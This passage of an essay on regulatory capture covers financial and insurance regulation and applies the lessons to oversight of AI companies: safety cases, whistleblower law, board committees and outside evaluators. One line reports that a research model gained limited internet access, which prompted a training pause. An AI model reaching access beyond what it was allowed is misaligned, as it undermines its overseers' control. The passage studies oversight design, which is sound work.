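Kwak ends his chapter with several ways to limit cultural capture, but he is not optimistic about them. The influence he describes comes from human contact that agencies need, and he asks how anybody could stop regulators from wanting decent relations with people they will meet again. Several of his proposals began as defences against material capture. There is little evidence that they change what officials believe, so the case for each depends mostly on which mechanism it could plausibly weaken.

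### Job moves and professional standards

Kwak suggests lengthening the period during which former regulators may not lobby their old agency. This mainly reduces a material incentive, but it could also weaken identification, because officials who can't go straight into lobbying have less reason to see the industry as the next stage of their career. It would also prevent some former regulators from lobbying friends who still work at the agency. Kwak notes that job moves create social ties that influence even officials who would never take an industry job.

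American insurance regulators have had no such limit at the national level. Each state regulates its own insurers, and the state commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators defend close relationships with industry*, the NAIC's conflict-of-interest policy doesn't address officials who leave and immediately lobby their former colleagues. Kathleen Birrane, a former Maryland commissioner, told the site that she had not taken the job to enhance her legal practice, which was already doing well. That is a reasonable answer to a suspicion of material capture, but it doesn't settle whether friendship and a shared outlook affect regulators in general, since they can do so without any career motive.

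A ban on later lobbying also does nothing about officials who already identify with an industry because of an earlier career in it. The Dutch surveys suggest that a strong professional identity can protect against this. Moss and Carpenter's *Conclusion* describes two ideas from their volume that could help build such an identity. Nolan McCarty recommends that agencies overseeing complex industries give key staff training and career paths that depend less on the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that oversees gun dealers, and found that the more independent agencies had developed scientific expertise. But food and gun regulators face very different politics, so the comparison can't show how much of the independence came from expertise.

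Only one of Kwak's proposals directly targets status. He suggests prosecuting bankers or their firms where the facts justify it, which might lower the prestige of finance. Nobody can rely on such prosecutions as a measure against capture, because prosecutors should bring cases on their merits rather than to change an industry's prestige.

### What the Federal Reserve changed

After the crisis, the Fed took much of the authority to supervise the largest banks away from the New York Fed. In 2010 it created a committee, with members from Washington and several regional Reserve Banks, which came to direct that supervision. This should weaken the pressure of personal relationships, because the people who settle disagreements no longer see the bank's managers every day. It helps less if information doesn't reach those people, as may have happened with Segarra's evidence about Goldman.

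In November 2016 the Fed also tightened its rules for departing staff. More of its senior examiners became subject to a one-year ban on working for banks they had overseen, and Reserve Bank officers could not represent a bank before Fed staff for a year after leaving.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on capture risk at the Fed in 2017, the OCC in 2019 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 2020. It found that each bank regulator had policies to protect its supervisors' independence but needed to improve them or apply them better. The GAO paid particular attention to how examiners documented their decisions and how the regulators handled conflicts of interest.

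Keeping an examiner's first draft on file lets later readers see whether a finding was softened and ask why. But records cannot reveal doubts that never occurred to the examiner, so an agency could pass an audit of its safeguards, like the GAO's, while its examiners still thought like bankers.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is a discouraging example of how supervision worked after these changes. The Fed's review that April found supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion. This resembles the advice Segarra got about the word "definitely", although the San Francisco Fed supervised this bank and the review traced the pressure partly to a policy change in Washington. Moving supervisory authority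 farther from the bank does not help if the people who receive it also want less confrontation.

### Paying someone to speak for consumers

Another approach keeps officials' ties to industry but adds ties to other groups. *Negotiated rulemaking* invites competing groups to work out a proposed rule with the agency, which makes relationships more open and less informal. *Tripartism*, proposed by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, goes further by giving an outside public-interest group full access to the regulatory process and the legal right to act against violations afterwards. The regulator then has to deal regularly with a group that sees the same documents as the firm but has different aims. This group could be captured too, so the design relies on several groups competing for the role.

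In *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz looks for evidence in insurance regulation, where two kinds of programme have long existed. Tripartite programmes help private consumer groups take part in regulation, while in "proxy advocacy" a government office represents consumers before another agency.

Texas's proxy advocate is the Office of Public Insurance Counsel, an independent agency since 1991. It reviews insurers' rates and policy forms, files objections and can intervene as a party in rate hearings. The NAIC says its tripartite programme, which brings consumer representatives into meetings alongside regulators, dates from the same year. The programme's 2026 list has 23 funded and 20 unfunded representatives. Funding covers only travel to NAIC meetings, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Birny Birnbaum Gives Up NAIC Consumer Rep Role* (2024).

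*The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) summarises Schwarcz's chapter, in which he found considerable potential in several of these programmes and thought that the two most successful forms could work especially well together. The conditions he identified are that the representatives have a shared purpose and focus, and that their organisations have both expertise and legitimacy.

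In 2009 he was one of the NAIC programme's funded representatives, and he signed a letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2009), that urged Congress to leave rule-making to an independent government agency and keep the NAIC as an adviser. He therefore knew how such programmes run, but he was also assessing a kind of work he had done himself.

Birny Birnbaum, the best-known of the NAIC's consumer representatives, was less hopeful. He had expertise from his time as chief economist at the Texas insurance department, before he ran a consumer group. In 2009 he complained that over a thousand industry representatives, many of them former regulators, lobbied the NAIC during and between its meetings. He told PropertyCasualty360 (2009) that the consumer budget was $120,000, less than one lobbyist's salary.

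The programme had 41 representatives by 2023, but Birnbaum did not think they had much effect. Regulators "sort of listen to what I say", he said in InsuranceNewsNet's *Longtime consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum to retire from NAIC duties*, but the industry had far more influence. The regulator who chaired the NAIC's consumer committee told ThinkAdvisor that everyone who worked with him had learned from him, when he left the role in early 2024. Officials can evidently like and respect an advocate without often agreeing with him. Perhaps he wanted more than the evidence justified, but his experience suggests that including advocates in meetings does not by itself balance the influence of a thousand other people.

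Texas's advocate is in a stronger position in one respect, because it is a party to hearings and can put evidence on the record. *Perilous Proxies* (Stein, 2012) compared such offices, mainly by their success in disputes over utility and railway prices. State advocates represented consumers best when they were independent of political influence. Federal advocates, mostly short-lived offices that Congress created in the 1970s, did less well overall, and independence seemed to make them worse. Stein argues that they needed features that kept them accountable to consumers in particular. An advocate free of all influence may also lose touch with the people they are supposed to represent.

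### Outside reviewers and official dissenters

Consumer advocates can object to a decision but may share the regulator's mistaken assumptions. To counter models borrowed from industry, Kwak proposes that outside academics check the data and methods behind an agency's decisions, as some agencies' advisory boards already do. Before 2008, this might have exposed bank regulators to Robert Shiller's research on housing bubbles. Kwak also sees a role for the White House office that reviews federal regulations, because its staff deal with every industry and have different loyalties and friends from a bank regulator's. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz would have that office also review agencies' decisions not to act, which other checks easily miss.

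Luigi Zingales argues in the same volume that academic economists may also be captured. An agency that relies on them for advice could then absorb the industry's outlook from them, even if its own staff have had little contact with banks.

Even an independent expert may fail to change policy. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told the central bankers at Jackson Hole that changes in finance were making the global system less stable. One concern was that fund managers had reasons to take hidden risks of rare but severe losses, which value-at-risk leaves out. Donald Kohn, soon to be the Fed's vice chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, strongly criticised him. According to Kwak, Fed policy "did not budge".

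Rajan had expertise, prestige and the full attention of policymakers, so better access for critics would not have helped. His warning stands out now because it came true. Central bankers hear many warnings that don't, so rejecting one is not proof of bias. But the policymakers who rejected Rajan's did not have to explain in writing which of his premises was wrong, say what evidence would change their minds, or revisit the question a year later.

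Kwak's proposal to appoint "devil's advocates" inside agencies could create some of those duties. They would argue against the prevailing view and force colleagues to justify it with evidence. This targets bias more directly than a guest lecture, and it makes disagreement part of somebody's job, so that the person who objects isn't being disloyal. Kwak also wants agencies to recruit people from a wider range of backgrounds. These recruits might dissent because they disagree rather than because they were assigned to, though they too may come to share their colleagues' outlook.

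*Regulatory Contrarians* (McDonnell and Schwarcz, 2011) says an official critic needs privileged access to the regulator, independence in budget, staff or priorities, enough authority to get a hearing, and a duty to report on failings. Existing examples in finance include ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and research bodies. McDonnell and Schwarcz expect such critics to reduce the risk that regulators fail to adapt to new dangers, but only modestly. That seems about right, because colleagues can learn to discount a person who is paid to disagree.

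Laboratory evidence is better for a related exercise, in which litigants listed the weaknesses in their own case and became less biased. This suggests asking the person who favours a release to write the case against it, in addition to appointing someone else to argue it. Nobody has shown that the exercise reduces bias in a safety researcher who has spent months on a model.

### What distance costs

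Keeping officials away from industry would weaken most of the social mechanisms of capture, but officials would also learn less. Reiss points out that industry usually has information nobody else has, and more reason to share it with a friendly regulator. The Fed examiner who worried about offending Goldman had a similar concern.

Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, analyses the trade-off with a formal model of three actors: a politician or other principal who wants good policy, an official who makes the policy, and an industry group. The principal wants a particular type of official in the post. The group then spends effort on influencing the official, which shifts the official's preferences toward the group's before the policy is set. Some of these efforts only shift preferences, while others also produce information that makes the effects of the policy less uncertain.

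An official nobody can influence gives the group less reason to produce information. Tai therefore finds that the principal generally does better with an official who can be swayed by the informative kind of effort but starts out more opposed to the industry than the principal is.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a rule's strictness can range from 0 to 100, and the principal wants 50. An industry study would reduce the harm caused by uncertainty from 400 to 100, but the industry will pay for the study only if the rule moves 10 points in its favour. The principal's loss is the square of the rule's distance from 50, plus the harm caused by uncertainty.

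| Official | Starts at | Final rule | Loss from distance | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can influence | 50 | 50 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Swayed by hospitality | 50 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Swayed by studies | 50 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Swayed by studies, stricter at first | 60 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The immune official sets the right level of strictness but knows little about what the rule will do. The official in the last row gives up 10 points, ends at the strictness the principal wanted, and also has a useful study.

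This depends on predicting how far the official will move. If contact with the industry shifted the strict official by 30 points instead of 10, the rule would end at 30 and the total loss would be 500, worse than with the immune official. In practice, an industry can also choose which studies to show. Tai illustrates the logic with two SEC rulemakings, but these examples do not test how often real officials behave this way.

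Reiss expects firms to confide in regulators they are friendly with, while the principal in Tai's model prefers an official who starts out somewhat opposed to the firm. Both can be right, because a firm may tell a friendly regulator about a problem to get help with it, and may produce evidence for a sceptical regulator because it has something to gain by persuading them. Tai's model was not built for AI companies, but extending it to them suggests appointing a head of safety who is more cautious than the board and whom test results can persuade. It also gives a reason to limit influences that carry no information, such as a share price or a launch party, before limiting technical contact.

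### Measures at AI companies in late 2026

AI companies and lawmakers have introduced versions of several of these measures, though mostly for reasons other than cultural capture. Nobody has measured their effect on what safety staff believe, so the second column of the table is an inference from the theory.

| Measure | What it could weaken | Who controls it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with internal access | Shared models, in-group loyalty | The company grants access | Evaluators may come to depend on the company |
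| Safety cases and required reviews | Borrowed judgment, quiet softening | The company | Author and reviewer may share assumptions |
| Protected reporting channels | Fear of colleagues and managers | The state and the company | No help if nobody sees a problem |
| Publication rights | Pressure to soften findings | Whoever can veto or redact | Outsiders may lack the data to judge |
| Safety staff reporting to the board | Deference to product managers | The board | Directors rely on what staff tell them |

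OpenAI described its new review process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, which showed that it would accept at least a short delay.

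A written safety case helps against borrowed judgment because it sets out the premises. If four colleagues are confident because of one test, the document should show this, and a reviewer can then challenge the test. If the review happens before staff use the model, fewer customers and colleagues are waiting for the answer. But a safety case is an argument for a conclusion, and the auditors and agents in the experiments on conflicts of interest leaned toward their client even when they tried to be impartial. A company could counter this by having a second team write the case against release and keeping both documents. Since OpenAI controls the process, it can also decide how much disagreement to accept before it holds back a model.

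Segarra's lawsuit exposed a lack of protection for people who report breaches of mere guidance. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, addresses this gap. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for not following it. It also bars retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

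The law's retaliation rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so they cover safety staff well. They may not cover an engineer who builds models, as Coxon did. The reporting channel mainly helps people like Segarra, who see a problem and need a safe way to report it. It can't help when a researcher has sincerely come to think the company's threshold is sensible, because that researcher sees nothing to report.

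Some evidence supports publication as a safeguard. Moss and Carpenter cite research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that American mine safety regulators enforced the rules more aggressively after highly publicised disasters. A right to publish could bring attention before a disaster, if the company can't veto the result. METR had a partial version of this right at Anthropic, where it could disclose redactions. Employees usually have less freedom.

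Reporting directly to the board addresses Paul Moore's complaint about the reporting lines at HBOS. In September 2024 OpenAI turned its safety and security committee into an independent board committee that could delay a release. However, the company said its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations. If managers do the briefing, findings can be softened as they move up the hierarchy, as they were at the New York Fed. Private meetings between directors and the evaluators who ran the tests would be a better safeguard, especially if junior staff attended without their boss.

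### Who watches the evaluators

Outside evaluators come closest to challenging assumptions shared across a whole company, because their jobs, and usually their friendships, don't depend on it. But they need close contact with the company to get good access. METR's staff spent weeks working at Anthropic, and an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Many evaluators also come from the same research field as the people they assess, and may hope to work at an AI company.

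The remedies from regulation apply here with some adjustment:

- **Identity:** evaluators could agree not to join a company for a year after assessing it.
- **Relationships:** staff could rotate between companies, with enough overlap to pass on what they have learned.
- **Shared models:** a separate group could review whether the company's thresholds measure the right thing, instead of only whether a model has crossed them.
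- **Dependence:** a government or a levy on all developers could pay for the work, so that no single company supplies both the access and the resources.

Using several evaluators would also help, up to a point. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that dividing oversight between regulators makes collusion with industry harder, because each regulator has only part of the information. Moss and Carpenter contrast this with McCarty's work on very complex industries, where the main problem may be a shortage of expertise, and splitting a small pool of experts could leave every overseer more dependent on insiders. AI evaluation seems closer to McCarty's case, since few people can do it well. Two strong teams that choose their own tests would probably be more useful than six that all rely on the company's tests.

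None of these arrangements is tripartism as Ayres and Braithwaite described it, which would give an outside group the right to enforce the rules as well as access to information. METR had access to Anthropic by agreement and could publish criticism, but it could not stop a release. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework.
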